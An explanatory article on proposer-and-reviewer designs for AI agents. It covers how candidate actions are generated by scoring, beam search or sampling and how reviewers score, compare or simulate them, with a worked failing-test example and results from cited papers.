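# Proposer-and-reviewer architectures for AI agents: how candidate actions are generated and how one is chosen

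## What does it mean to separate proposing an action from choosing it?

In a proposer-and-reviewer architecture, one component of an AI agent, the proposer, generates or ranks possible actions, and another, the reviewer, chooses among them. In recent agents both are usually large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind chatbots, though a search procedure or a set of coded checks can also serve as the reviewer. These names are not standard, and papers also call the proposer a generator, policy, nominator or draft model, and the reviewer a selector, verifier, critic or ranker.

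An agent works in a loop. It takes an action, such as typing a command into a terminal or clicking on a web page. The environment returns an observation, such as the command's output, and the agent then picks its next action. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) defines the agent's state as the instructions, the task description, and every past action and observation in order. A policy is a rule that assigns a probability, π(a|s), to each possible action a in state s. The loop ends when the agent submits its work or runs out of time or room for text. On many tasks, a checker then scores the result 1 or 0 but doesn't score individual steps.

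The simplest agent draws one action from its policy and executes it. ReAct, an influential design from 2022, works this way. It reasons once about the situation, then acts without comparing alternatives. Because the draw is random, the same agent may solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. A bad draw can also do lasting damage. Kang, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mid-Harness* that every command changes the environment in which later commands run, so one wrong package install can hold up an agent that was capable of generating a better command.

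### A failing test

Suppose a coding agent faces a failing test and has four possible actions. The numbers below are invented.

| Action | Proposal weight | Chance of eventual success |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun the test | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Edit the function | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| Delete the test | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Read the log | 0.03 | 0.80 |

The proposal weight is the probability that the proposer gives to an action. The last column shows the action's value, in the reinforcement learning sense. If the only reward is a 1 for success or a 0 for failure at the end, and delay carries no penalty, this value is the probability of solving the task after taking that action, assuming the proposer alone makes every later choice. Rerunning the test can therefore still lead to a solution, since the proposer may do something more useful at the next step.

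An agent that executes its first idea succeeds at the average of these values, weighted by how often it takes each action:

0.60 × 0.40 + 0.25 × 0.55 + 0.12 × 0.05 + 0.03 × 0.80 = 0.4075

The average is about 41%, although one available action had a value of 80%. An action's advantage is its value minus this average. Reading the log has an advantage of about 0.39, while rerunning the test, which the proposer ranks highest, has an advantage just below zero.

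Real agents sometimes loop, repeating a command that has already failed. Bhandari and colleagues had an LLM judge review unassisted runs by two openly available models on 36 hard terminal tasks. The judge flagged looping in 24% of one model's runs and 42% of the other's.

A textbook result explains why the values assume that the proposer carries on alone. A policy that takes the action with the highest such value in every state does at least as well as the original policy from every state. A reviewer that knew the values in the last column would therefore lift the agent to 80% at this step, and perhaps higher if it kept choosing well afterwards. An actual reviewer can't see these values and has to estimate them from the task, the history and the wording of the actions.

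### The stages of a decision

Sumers, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents*, gave the split its standard description in a framework known as CoALA. It divides the planning of an action into three stages:

- Proposal generates one or more candidate actions, usually by sampling them from an LLM.
- Evaluation gives each candidate a value, which may come from hand-written rules, from the LLM's own probabilities, from a learned scoring function or from further reasoning.
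- Selection picks a candidate to execute, or rejects them all and returns to proposal.

The idea is much older than language models. Sumers and colleagues trace it to Soar, a program architecture of the 1980s in which one set of rules generated and ranked possible actions and the program then took the highest-ranked one.

Some agents skip stages. ReAct only proposes an action. SayCan, a kitchen robot, only evaluates, because its options are a fixed list of 551 skills. Tree of Thoughts, which solves puzzles by searching over intermediate reasoning steps, proposes, evaluates and selects. In 2023, most language agents still only proposed a single action.

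In a proposer-and-reviewer agent, the proposer handles the first stage and the reviewer handles the other two. The roles overlap a little, though, because a proposer that attaches a weight to each action has already done some evaluating. It matters a great deal whether those weights also determine which actions the reviewer examines.

Kang and colleagues' system has the structure in its plainest form. At each step it samples N actions from the proposer, all from the same history h:

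a¹, …, aᴺ ~ π(· | h)

At each step, the proposer generates a set of candidate actions. The reviewer chooses one, and the harness (the software that connects the model to the terminal) executes it. The system discards the rest and draws a new set at the next step. This procedure is usually called turn-level best-of-N.

The reviewer must choose from the proposed set, so even a perfect reviewer cannot choose an action that is missing from it. Some game-playing programs replace this hard shortlist with soft weighting, in which every legal move stays available and the proposal weights determine how much of the search each move receives.

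### Why divide the work

One reason to separate proposing from choosing is the number of possible actions. In the text adventure Zork, the player types commands, and the game recognises 697 words. *Keep CALM and Explore* (Yao, Rao and colleagues, 2020) calculates that these allow some 200 billion four-word commands. Almost all of them, such as "eat troll with egg", mean nothing to the game at a given moment. The web pages that *Mind2Web* (Deng, Gu and colleagues, 2023) collected from real sites had an average of 1,135 elements each. That was too many to feed to the larger models of the time at a reasonable cost, so a small model drew up a shortlist first. In the board game Diplomacy, a player gives orders to every unit at once. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) reports that with up to 17 units and an average of 26 valid orders for each, the combinations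 often exceed 10²⁰ in a single turn, so its program considers only a sample.

No reviewer could compare all the options in such settings, so something has to produce a short list. The same is true for a coding agent, whose commands are free text rather than choices from a fixed list. The failing-test example simplifies this by including only four actions.

The other reason is that judging an action may be easier than thinking of it. Researchers call this difference the generation-verification gap, and *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) distinguishes several kinds. Recognising a name in a list can be easier than recalling it, checking a solution to a computational problem can be easier than finding one, and a reader can recognise great prose without being able to write it. In the paper's experiments, which concern facts, models from four open families were trained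 on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models consistently learned to tell true statements from false ones before they could supply the answers themselves.

Kang and colleagues tested the choice of terminal commands, which bears more directly on agents than recognising facts does. Their proposer, a small model called TMAX-9B, succeeded in 50.0% of its runs on a set of terminal tasks when it worked alone. When it generated eight candidates at each step and compared them in pairs, its success rate rose to 54.8%. With GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, as the reviewer, the rate reached 68.0%. The first gain is modest, but it is the better evidence that a model can be more reliable at judging actions than at proposing them, because no outside knowledge entered the system. The larger gain owes much to the stronger model's own ability, but it does show that the small model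 was already generating useful actions and failing to pick them reliably.

The asymmetry may not hold for an agent's reviewer. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) says a large literature repeatedly finds verification easier, but that literature compares producing a solution with checking one against a given standard. The same paper cites a contrary result, in which LLMs were better at writing test oracles (the rules that decide whether a program's output is right) than at telling which oracles were correct. An agent's reviewer must predict what a command would do in the current environment before anyone has run it, rather than check a finished solution. Kang and colleagues identify that prediction as the central difficulty.

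### What the reviewer is allowed to do

Reviewers differ in how far they can intervene. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) arranges them on a scale from gate to ranker to corrector. The survey covers reviewers that use a world model, a model that predicts the result of an action, but the scale fits other reviewers equally well.

A gate accepts or rejects one proposed action. *Think Before You Act* (2026) presents a gate for agents that change records and make bookings. Before certain actions go ahead, coded checks examine the state of the tools, and a separate decision model assesses the conversation. The model's output must clear a probability threshold, but the model never picks the action. In the failing-test example, a gate could block the deletion of the test, but it could not choose reading the log instead.

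A ranker compares several candidates and executes the best. In *Think Twice, Act Once* (2026), a ranker for embodied agents has a trained model give several yes-or-no verdicts on each candidate, then takes the action with the highest share of yeses. A pure ranker must always choose one of its candidates, even if the only two are rerunning a test and deleting it.

A corrector can reject the whole set and request new proposals. Li and colleagues give the example of WAC, a web agent that predicts the outcome of each candidate action. A judge then gives each candidate a confidence score and a reason. If every candidate scores below a threshold, WAC returns the weak actions and the judge's reasons to the proposer, which tries again. On VisualWebArena, a benchmark of web tasks, this method consistently did better than ranking alone.

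Some systems fall between these types. The larger model in Mind2Web chooses among page elements in groups of up to five, and each group includes the option "None". It can therefore reject every element on the shortlist, but the small model does not then propose more.

### Designs that look similar

Trajectory-level best-of-N also generates several options and keeps one, but each option is a complete attempt at the task. For example, *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) records N full runs, turns each into a set of claims, checks the claims and selects the run with the strongest evidence. Because selection happens after the runs finish, it can't change any step within them. If all N runs begin by rerunning the failing test, the judge can't pick one that began differently. The method also needs N copies of the environment. Bhandari and colleagues doubt that this is practical for an agent working on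 a user's own machine, where no spare copies exist. Turn-level selection needs only one environment, because only the chosen action runs.

Methods such as Self-Refine and Reflexion use criticism to improve later attempts. Reflexion has an LLM reflect on a failed episode and store the lesson, for instance that a kitchen has no dishwasher, for the next attempt. The criticism makes better proposals more likely, but the method doesn't compare alternatives or require approval of a particular action before it takes effect. A corrector can also return its reasons to the proposer, but the new proposals must still pass review.

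Many agents that pair a fast model with a slow one are not proposer-and-reviewer systems either. *Agents Thinking Fast and Slow* (Christakopoulou, Mourad and Matarić, 2024) presents a design, tried out on a sleep-coaching assistant, in which a slow Reasoner makes plans and writes its beliefs about the user to a memory. A fast Talker reads the memory and converses with the user, sometimes using beliefs that are already out of date. The Reasoner thus shapes the Talker's behaviour in advance and does not normally choose among its drafts. The paper draws on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's account of thinking, in which a fast system keeps offering suggestions and a slow system endorses some of them. That account fits a proposer and a reviewer better than it fits the Talker and the Reasoner.

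*System-1.x* (Saha, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) divides the work between two planners by difficulty, and neither reviews the other's proposals. A controller breaks a planning problem, such as a maze, into easy and hard parts. It gives the easy parts to a fast planner and the hard parts to a slow planner that searches, then joins the results end to end.

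## How does the proposer produce a list of candidate actions?

Some environments offer a complete list of possible actions. A web page, for example, has a fixed set of buttons, links and text boxes, so a proposer can score each one and pass the k best to the reviewer. Terminal commands are free text, so the proposer has to write its own candidates. It can use beam search, which looks for the k most probable sequences of words, or draw k independent samples from its policy.

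### Scoring a known list

MindAct, a web agent that Deng and colleagues built in 2023 to go with their Mind2Web benchmark, is still a clear example of scoring. Each action consists of a page element and an operation, such as clicking the element or typing into it. Simple rules first discard elements that are invisible or carry little meaning, which leaves an average of 580 per page, about half the original number. In the training data, these rules also discarded the correct element about 5% of the time.

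A small language model with 86 million parameters then scores each remaining element. Its input is the task, the agent's previous actions, and a description of the element that covers its tag, text and main attributes, and its parent and children in the page's code. Deng and colleagues trained the model on human demonstrations as a yes-or-no classifier, with the element the person used as the positive example and random elements from the same page as negatives. The score therefore estimates how well an element matches what a person would have used next, not the action's value.

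The 50 highest-scoring elements go to the larger model in groups of five. The elements it picks form new groups, and the process repeats until one element remains or the model answers "None" for every group.

The natural measure of such a proposer is candidate recall, the share of steps at which the candidate set includes a correct action. With 50 elements, MindAct's recall was 88.9% for new tasks on familiar websites, 85.3% for unfamiliar websites and 85.7% for entirely new domains. The larger model therefore could not choose correctly on 11% to 15% of steps. Tasks took about seven actions on average, so these misses can affect a much larger share of tasks.

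In *Dual-View Visual Contextualization for Web Navigation*, Kil, Song and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of shorter lists. They also trained an improved small model that reads each element alongside its neighbours on the screen and uses features of the page's image. The table gives their results for new tasks on familiar websites. The last column shows how often the larger model picked the correct element from the original MindAct list.

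| Elements passed on | Recall, MindAct | Recall, improved model | Correct picks, MindAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.4% | 38.4% | 24.0% |
| 5 | 61.0% | 71.6% | 39.2% |
| 10 | 73.5% | 79.7% | 41.4% |
| 50 | 88.9% | 90.1% | 42.0% |

The improved model gained 13 points of recall with a list of one element but only about one point with a list of 50, because a long list can include the correct element even when the model ranks it low. Lengthening the MindAct list from 10 to 50 elements added 15 points of recall, but correct picks rose by less than one point. The larger model evidently made little use of the correct elements that the small model had ranked low.

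Removing the shortlist did not help either. When Kil and colleagues gave the larger model the whole page, it picked correctly only 38.6% of the time. That model had just 220 million parameters, though, and a 2026 model might do much better with a full page. Cost can also determine the length of the list. Deng and colleagues passed only ten elements to GPT-4 because of their budget.

Agents with large tool libraries can use the same method. A tool is a program the agent can call, such as a calendar or a database search, and each has a written description. Hundreds of descriptions take up a lot of the text a model can read at once, so a search component can score each one against the user's request and show the model only the best matches. The model may then miss a useful tool because its description is uninformative.

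In the failing-test example, a list of the top two actions would contain rerunning the test and editing the function. Reading the log ranks fourth, so it would never appear, no matter how often the agent faced the same situation.

### Beam search

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The probability of a whole command is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. There are too many possible commands to list, so beam search keeps a fixed number of promising beginnings. At each step, it extends each beginning by one token and keeps the most probable results.

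This procedure can miss a probable command. Suppose the search keeps two beginnings, and the model gives the first word "open" a probability of 0.5, "take" 0.3 and "push" 0.2. The search keeps "open" and "take". After the second word, its two most probable commands are "open case" at 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.20 and "open door" at 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.175. "Push rug" would have come second at 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19, but the search had already dropped "push".

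In 2020, Yao and colleagues used beam search in CALM, a proposer for text adventures. They trained GPT-2, an early language model, on 426 transcripts of people playing such games, excluding transcripts of the 28 games in their test. CALM takes the last two observations and the command between them as input. Its search keeps 40 partial commands at each step, and it proposes the 30 most probable complete commands. A separate network, the reviewer, learns the commands' value from the points the game awards.

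Together, the proposer and reviewer earned an average of 9.4% of the maximum score. The best earlier program that also worked without a list of valid commands from the game earned 5.6%. Choosing at random from the same 30 commands earned 1.8%, so most of the score depended on the reviewer.

The agent scored 5.6% with a list of 10 commands, 9.6% with 20, 9.4% with 30 and 9.2% with 40. Each figure except the one for 30 commands comes from a single training run, so the small differences between 20, 30 and 40 mean little. Yao and colleagues explain the much lower score with 10 by saying that the ten most probable commands are usually common ones such as "east", while more complex commands come further down the list.

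They also tested the proposer alone. At each step of a game's walkthrough (a sequence of commands that wins the game), they checked whether CALM's list contained the next command. They also measured how many of the commands that would have had some effect were on the list. The first 15 proposals covered about 30% of these effective commands, and the next 15 added about 10% more. A simpler model based on counts of word pairs gained little from the longer list. At 30 proposals, CALM's list contained the walkthrough command in 20% more game states than the simpler model's did. Longer lists also had a larger share of useless commands.

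CALM's list of 30 commands can still omit the one the player needs, as a passage from Zork shows. The player is in a living room where a rug hides a trap door, and the walkthrough command is "push rug". The list includes ten directions, three ways of opening the trophy case, "get rug" and "take rug", but no command that would push the rug aside. After the rug has moved, the next list includes both "push rug" and "move rug". Two commands later, the player is in the dark with an unlit lantern, and the list includes "sing" and "shout" but not "turn on lantern".

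Another weakness of beam search is that it ranks sequences of words, so one action can take up several places on the list under different wordings, as the three versions of opening the case do. An action can also miss the list because its probability is split among many wordings, even if its total probability is high.

### Drawing independent samples

Recent terminal agents usually sample their candidate actions. Kang et al. and Bhandari et al. both drew four or eight candidates per step in their main experiments. Their proposers reason before each action, so each candidate follows a new round of reasoning about the same history. An action's proposal weight is its total probability across all the reasoning that could lead to it and all the ways of wording it. The model never outputs this number, so researchers can only estimate it by drawing many samples.

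The chance that an action reaches the reviewer follows directly from its weight. If an action has weight p, one sample misses it with probability 1 − p. The samples are independent, so all k of them miss it with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The action therefore appears at least once with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The table applies this formula to the failing test.

| Action | Weight | 2 samples | 4 samples | 8 samples |
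|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun the test | 0.60 | 84% | 97% | 99.9% |
| Edit the function | 0.25 | 44% | 68% | 90% |
| Delete the test | 0.12 | 23% | 40% | 64% |
| Read the log | 0.03 | 6% | 11% | 22% |

Reading the log is the best action, but it reaches the reviewer 11% of the time with four samples and 22% of the time with eight. It would take 23 samples to give it an even chance of reaching the reviewer, and 76 to give it a 90% chance. Sampling still includes this action more often than a top-two list, which always excludes it, but a top-four list would always include it. The chance of sampling an action depends on its weight, while a ranked list selects actions only by their position.

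Many of the samples are repeats. Adding up a column of the table gives the average number of different actions in the set, which is about 1.6 for two samples, 2.2 for four and 2.8 for eight. With two samples, the reviewer gets two identical actions 44% of the time, which may help explain why Bhandari and colleagues found that two samples per step performed about the same as one.

The gains from adding candidates also shrink, because the actions with large weights appear early. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the reviewer, four candidates per step raised the success rate of Kang and colleagues' small proposer by about 15 points, and going from four to eight added only about three more. These results are only indirect evidence about the candidate sets. Kang and colleagues could not measure candidate recall, because terminal commands have no answer key like the one Mind2Web has for page elements.

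### Temperature

The usual way to make samples more varied is to raise the temperature, a setting that changes the probabilities of the next token. A model gives every possible token v a raw score zᵥ. At temperature τ, the probability of choosing v is

P(v) = exp(zᵥ/τ) / Σᵤ exp(zᵤ/τ)

where the sum runs over all tokens u. At τ = 1 the model uses its ordinary probabilities. A lower temperature favours the leading tokens, and at τ = 0 the model always takes the top one. A higher temperature moves the probabilities closer together.

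Suppose that each action in the failing-test example were a single token and that the example's weights were for a temperature of 1. At 0.8, the setting Kang and colleagues used, the weight of reading the log would fall from 0.03 to 0.016, and the chance that eight samples include it would fall from 22% to 12%. At 1.5, the weight would rise to 0.067 and the chance to 42%. The weight of deleting the test would also rise, from 0.12 to 0.17, because a higher temperature makes unlikely actions more likely, whether they are good or bad.

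Many systems also exclude the least likely tokens. Bhandari and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1.0 but kept only the most likely tokens whose combined probability reached 95%, a method called nucleus sampling or top-p. This protects against nonsense, but it can also reduce a small probability to zero. In the example, the three most likely actions have a combined probability of 97%. If the first token determined the action, the cutoff would remove reading the log, and the model would never propose it, however many times it sampled.

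*Learning from Trials and Errors* (2026) measured the trade-off in an embodied agent (one that acts in a physical or simulated space) whose reviewer scores candidate actions before the agent executes one. The success rate was 52.6% at a temperature of 0, where the candidates are nearly identical. It peaked at 60.0% at a temperature of 1.25, was still 59.8% at 1.5, and dropped sharply from 1.75 upward. The paper attributes the drop to incoherent or physically impossible candidates, which even an accurate reviewer cannot turn into good actions.

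The best temperature, however, depends on the model and the task. In *DORA Explorer*, Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino (2026) had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model choose repeatedly among options with unknown chances of a reward. Over 500 choices, it picked the best option 10% of the time at a temperature of 0.7, 13% at 1.0 and 68% at 1.5, although temperatures above 1 produced more invalid answers.

Raising the temperature may add little variety when a model's outputs have already become too uniform. *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026) tested an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on games at temperatures of 0.3, 0.8 and 1.3. Each increase clearly widened the original model's range of moves. After supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples, the range was narrower, and raising the temperature did not restore it. Proposers trained similarly may have the same problem.

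### Duplicates and diversity

Temperature affects which tokens the proposer samples, but the reviewer needs candidates that are different actions. Gurjar and colleagues point out that "open the wooden door" and "open the wooden box" differ by only one word but have different consequences. Other commands share few words and do the same thing. A proposer can therefore produce eight differently worded candidates that all describe the same action.

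Removing duplicates requires a rule for when two actions are the same. *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (2026), which trains agents to operate graphical interfaces, treats two clicks as equal if their positions differ by no more than 5% of the screen's width and height, and any two text entries as equal, whatever the text. That rule suits the paper's purpose of finding steps worth training on, but it would work poorly for filtering actions before review, because typing the right password and the wrong one would count as the same action.

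The paper draws eight samples at a step and measures how much they disagree. Its figures match the share of sample pairs that choose different actions. If six samples choose one action and two choose another, 12 of the 28 pairs differ, which gives 0.43. A split of five and three gives 0.54. The failing-test proposer would average 0.56, so its samples are already quite varied by this measure, but they still usually omit the best action.

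Adding together the scores of duplicate candidates favors actions that are proposed often. *WebOperator* (2025), a web agent that searches over possible actions, merges equivalent candidates and can add up their predicted rewards. In the paper's example, two equivalent actions with rewards of 0.4 each get a combined 0.8 and beat a different action with 0.5. In the failing-test example, eight samples would contain about five copies of rerunning the test. Even if the reviewer scored each action at its true value, those copies would total 5 × 0.40 = 2.0 and beat a single proposal to read the log at 0.80. Keeping one copy with its own score avoids this.

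The variety among sampled actions changes a great deal from step to step. *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026) measured this in a web agent using normalised entropy, which is 0 when all the samples agree and 1 when they are spread evenly. The samples agreed completely on about 40% of steps, and the entropy was above 0.6 on about 49%, so few steps fell in between.

When every sample proposes the same action, the reviewer has nothing to choose from. Often this does no harm, because the next action is obvious. But the samples can all agree on a wrong action, and they can agree even when the proposer has an alternative. If the proposer gives an action a probability of 0.03, eight independent samples will miss it about 78% of the time.

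This uneven pattern also makes an agent's average accuracy an unreliable guide to how much extra samples will help. Suppose the correct action has a weight of 1 on half of all steps and 0 on the other half. A single sample is right half the time. Putting p = 0.5 into the formula suggests that eight samples would include the correct action 99.6% of the time, but the true figure is still 50%, because extra samples help only on steps where the correct action's weight is strictly between 0 and 1.

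At some steps, a terminal agent's candidate actions differ in substance. Bhandari and colleagues compared the actions their reviewers chose with random picks from the same candidate sets, and the chosen actions edited files and ran tests significantly more often. That difference could not arise if the candidates at each step were just rewordings of one another.

Samples from one model resemble each other, even though they are statistically independent draws, because they come from the same probability distribution and start from the same history. The distribution often has one dominant action, and fine-tuning can make that action even more dominant. If training has made the model likely to misread an error message in a particular way, most of its samples will share the mistake.

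An alternative is to ask for several different actions in a single response. Gurjar and colleagues do this in their DORA system because they find that repeated single requests keep producing the same likely action. The inclusion formula doesn't apply to such a list, since each item can depend on the ones before it. DORA also discards any action that the agent has already tried in response to the same observation. In the failing-test example, discarding a rerun that had changed nothing would raise the log action's probability from 0.03 to 0.075. Eight independent samples from the remaining actions would then include it 46% of the time.

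On TextWorld, a set of text-based cooking games, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 45.5% with DORA, compared with 31.4% with ReAct. DORA also scores the candidates and decides when to explore, so the gain can't be attributed to the listing method alone.

Another approach retrains the proposer. In *Memory-Driven Self-Improvement for Decision Making with Large Language Models*, Yan, Ou and colleagues (2025) sample K actions from a language model and estimate each one's value from similar past experiences. They warn that a poorly matched proposer fills the candidate set with weak actions, so they periodically retrain it on stored actions, weighting higher-value actions more heavily. Yao and colleagues, by contrast, left CALM unchanged during play because they feared it would become too specialised to one game and lose the general knowledge that made its proposals useful elsewhere.

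## How does the reviewer choose among the candidates?

A language model can review candidate actions by scoring each one separately, comparing them two at a time, or reading the whole list and naming its choice. Kang and colleagues call these formats pointwise, pairwise and listwise. The three formats need very different numbers of model calls.

| Format | Calls for 8 candidates | Calls for 16 candidates |
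|---|---|---|
| Listwise | 1 | 1 |
| Pointwise, one score each | 8 | 16 |
| Pointwise, five verdicts each | 40 | 80 |
| Pairwise, every pair | 28 | 120 |
| Pairwise, tournament with four pivots | 22–25 | 62–65 |

Before review, Kang and colleagues' pairwise version drops any command that the harness can't parse and keeps only the first of several identical commands. If only one command is left, it runs without review.

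### Scoring one candidate at a time

A pointwise reviewer scores one action at a time without seeing the others, so all the calls can run in parallel. The scores must be comparable, which is difficult when the actions do different jobs. For example, a 6 for reading a log has to mean the same as a 6 for editing a function.

Kang and colleagues try to define each score in the reviewer's instructions. On their scale of 0 to 10, an action that repeats failed work gets 1 or 2, one that makes useful progress but leaves much to do gets 5 or 6, and only a clearly decisive action gets 10. A repeated test run can score at most 3 unless something new justifies it. An action that only prepares for later work normally scores at most 5. In the failing-test example, that last rule could lead the reviewer to score reading the log below editing the function, even though reading the log is the best action.

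*Think Twice, Act Once* has its reviewer answer a simpler question about each action: is it correct, yes or no? The paper's system, VEGAS, controls a household agent in a simulator. The agent sees a camera image and picks high-level actions such as "pick apple" or "navigate to table". At each step the proposer samples N = 16 candidates, each with a written line of reasoning. The reviewer reads the instruction, the earlier actions, the current image, and one candidate with its reasoning. It then writes its own reasoning and gives a verdict. It does this M = 5 times per candidate, and the score is the average, with yes counting as 1 and no as 0:

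score of candidate n = (vₙ₁ + vₙ₂ + … + vₙₘ) / M

The agent executes the candidate with the highest score. Each step takes 16 calls to the proposer and 80 to the reviewer. Because the calls run in parallel, a step took 8 seconds, compared with 3 seconds for a single action without review.

Repeating the verdict on each candidate reduces noise. Suppose a reviewer approves a certain good action 70% of the time and a certain bad one 40% of the time. The action with more approvals wins, and a coin flip settles ties. The reviewer then picks the good action 65% of the time with one verdict each, and 83% of the time with five. If the reviewer approves the bad action more often than the good one, more verdicts make the wrong choice more likely.

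The reviewer needed examples of wrong actions, and collections of household demonstrations contain almost none. The researchers began with about 4,500 successful runs for one benchmark and 6,500 for the other. OpenAI's o3 model wrote a failed version of each run, with mistakes such as fetching an apple when the task calls for a banana, or putting an object on the sofa instead of the bed. It also labelled the actions in both versions as correct or incorrect and explained each label. The researchers trained the reviewer, a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, on equal numbers of correct and incorrect actions. The proposer started from the same model but learned only from successful runs.

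Both benchmarks test the agent in rooms it has not seen. LangR has eight kinds of task with 100 instructions each. Some reword familiar requests, such as "yellow curved fruit" for a banana, and others involve more objects than any task in training. EB-ALFRED has six kinds of task with 50 instructions each, including long tasks and tasks that need common sense. The table gives success rates.

| Test | Proposer alone | With untrained reviewer | With trained reviewer |
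|---|---|---|---|
| LangR, average | 65% | 64% | 71% |
| LangR, more objects than in training | 25% | 30% | 34% |
| EB-ALFRED, average | 44% | 44% | 49% |
| EB-ALFRED, long tasks | 22% | 24% | 34% |
| EB-ALFRED, objects described by appearance | 48% | 46% | 41% |

The untrained reviewer, the same general-purpose Qwen model without the extra training, judged 16 sampled actions and on average brought no improvement. The trained reviewer helped most on tasks with many steps or objects. On tasks with objects described by their appearance, it scored 7 points lower than the proposer alone, a difference of only three or four tasks out of 50.

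The reviewer generalised to the mistakes of real proposers, even though o3 had invented the mistakes in its training data. Paired with a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model that it had never seen in training, it raised that model's success rate on EB-ALFRED from 30% to 38%. Training also worked fairly well when an 8-billion-parameter model wrote the data instead of o3, with a LangR average of 69%.

The researchers also checked whether the gain came merely from more computation by comparing VEGAS with a majority vote among sampled actions that used the same total number of model calls. The vote improved more slowly than VEGAS as the number of calls grew. On LangR, at least one of ten candidates was correct 89% of the time, as judged by o3.

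Without the camera image, the reviewer's average stayed at 71% on LangR and fell only from 49% to 47.5% on EB-ALFRED. The paper's explanation is that the proposer's reasoning already describes the scene in words. A reviewer that depends on this description would have trouble noticing that the proposer had misread the image. Both Kang and colleagues and Bhandari and colleagues instead hide the proposer's reasoning so that their reviewers judge only the action.

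### Comparing candidates with each other

A pairwise reviewer sees two actions and says which is better, so it needs no scale that works for every action. It does need a rule for turning many comparisons into one winner. In Kang and colleagues' version, the reviewer gives both actions a score from 1 to 10 and names a winner or a tie. Each comparison then counts in proportion to its margin:

weight = max(|score A − score B| / 9, 0.1)

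An action's final score is the weight of the comparisons it won plus half the weight of its ties, all divided by the weight of all its comparisons.

Suppose the reviewer prefers reading the log to rerunning the test by 8 to 3, and to deleting the test by 9 to 1, but prefers the edit to reading the log by 7 to 6. Reading the log has two wins, weighted 5/9 and 8/9, and one loss, weighted 1/9, so its final score is 13/14, or about 0.93. If the edit lost to rerunning the test by any margin, reading the log would finish ahead of the edit despite losing to it directly. Because of the weighting, a narrow loss, which could easily have been a win, lowers a candidate's score only slightly.

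The tournament avoids comparing every pair. In the first round, it arranges the candidates in a ring and compares each with its two neighbours. The four with the best results become pivots. In the second round, which can't start until the first has finished, each pivot is compared with every other candidate, including the other pivots. This saves only three to six of the 28 comparisons with eight candidates, but almost half of the comparisons with 16.

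A pairwise reviewer can also answer without writing any reasoning. The system reads the probabilities the model gives to "A" and "B" as its next token and rescales them to add up to 1. An action's score is its average probability of being preferred. Skipping the written reasoning worked slightly better for Kang and colleagues' 9-billion-parameter model, but worse for their 4-billion and 27-billion models.

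A listwise reviewer compares all the candidates in a single response. This format uses the least compute, but the model has to consider and rank every candidate at once. Bhandari and colleagues use it because pairwise tournaments took too much compute in small trials. They add that models without special training tend to need several criteria and repeated calls to produce usable scores for individual candidates. Their reviewer reads the full history and a numbered list of actions, then returns the number of its choice with a reason of one or two sentences. Its instructions are to favour concrete actions whose results the agent can check, and to mark down any action that repeats a failed attempt or submits the work too early.

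One of their examples resembles the failing test. A coding agent had to make a software package work with a newer version of NumPy, a numerical computing library, and still pass the package's tests. One test had failed two turns earlier. All eight candidates treated the failure as unrelated to the task, and five of them proposed rechecking things that already worked. The reviewer picked a candidate that proposed reading the code where the error occurred, because the task wouldn't be complete until the test passed. The agent went on to solve the task, which it had failed in three of four runs without a reviewer. Bhandari and colleagues selected this case to illustrate the method, so it doesn't show how often a reviewer helps in this way.

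Kang and colleagues compared the formats using one small model as both proposer and reviewer, with eight candidates per step. The success rate was 51.0% with listwise review, 52.4% with pointwise and 54.8% with pairwise. The reviewer's ability mattered more than the format, since the much larger gain with GPT-5.6 Sol came from a single listwise call per step.

### Estimating the chance of success

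The reviewers described so far judge whether an action seems correct or better than another. A critic is a model that learns to estimate an action's value, meaning the chance that the run eventually succeeds if the action is taken. It can be trained on complete runs by the proposer. For each step, the critic takes the state and action as input and learns to predict whether the run succeeded. After training, it can score each candidate without writing any reasoning.

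The network that chose commands for CALM in text adventures was an early reviewer of this type. Bhandari and colleagues also describe two projects that used critics trained on the proposer's own runs, one by Zainullina and colleagues on software engineering and one by Wang and colleagues on mathematical reasoning.

This way of training gives the critic little evidence about actions to which the proposer assigns low weight. In 1,000 runs that reach the failing test, the proposer would rerun the test about 600 times and read the log about 30 times. The critic would therefore have 20 times as much evidence about rerunning the test, a mediocre action, as about reading the log, the best one. About six of the 30 runs that read the log would also fail for later reasons, which would mislead the critic about that action. And if developers retrained the proposer, the values would change, because they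 depend on the choices this particular proposer makes later in the run.

### Trying actions out and simulating them

Executing an action is the surest way to find out what it does. In tree search, the agent tries an action, observes the result and perhaps continues for several steps, then returns to the starting point and tries another. Once it has explored enough branches, it commits to the branch that led to the best state. Koh and colleagues applied this method to web agents in 2024.

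The method works only if the agent can restore earlier states. A coding agent may be able to copy its files and put them back, but a web agent can't take back a message it has sent. Bhandari and colleagues judge actions before any of them runs, partly because they consider saving and restoring states impractical in many settings.

Simulation keeps the idea of looking ahead but replaces the real environment with a world model M, which predicts the next state from the current state s and a candidate action a:

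ŝ′ = M(s, a)

The world model can be an ordinary language model with suitable instructions. Li and colleagues distinguish models that predict the whole next state from models that predict only what changes. Predicting the whole state suits small, orderly worlds, and is about 99% accurate for a single step on some text-based household and science tasks. Predicting only the change is more efficient on the web, where a page can take thousands of tokens to describe but a click alters only a few elements.

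WebDreamer (Gu et al., 2025), a web agent, samples several actions, has a language model describe what each would do to the page, and chooses among them based on those descriptions. Gu et al. found that a plain-language description of the change worked about as well as a prediction of the page's code. However, the plain descriptions lost quality faster than the other formats as the simulation looked further ahead. Errors build up even in a very accurate model. If each step is 99% accurate and errors are independent, a 20-step forecast would be free of mistakes only 82% of the time.

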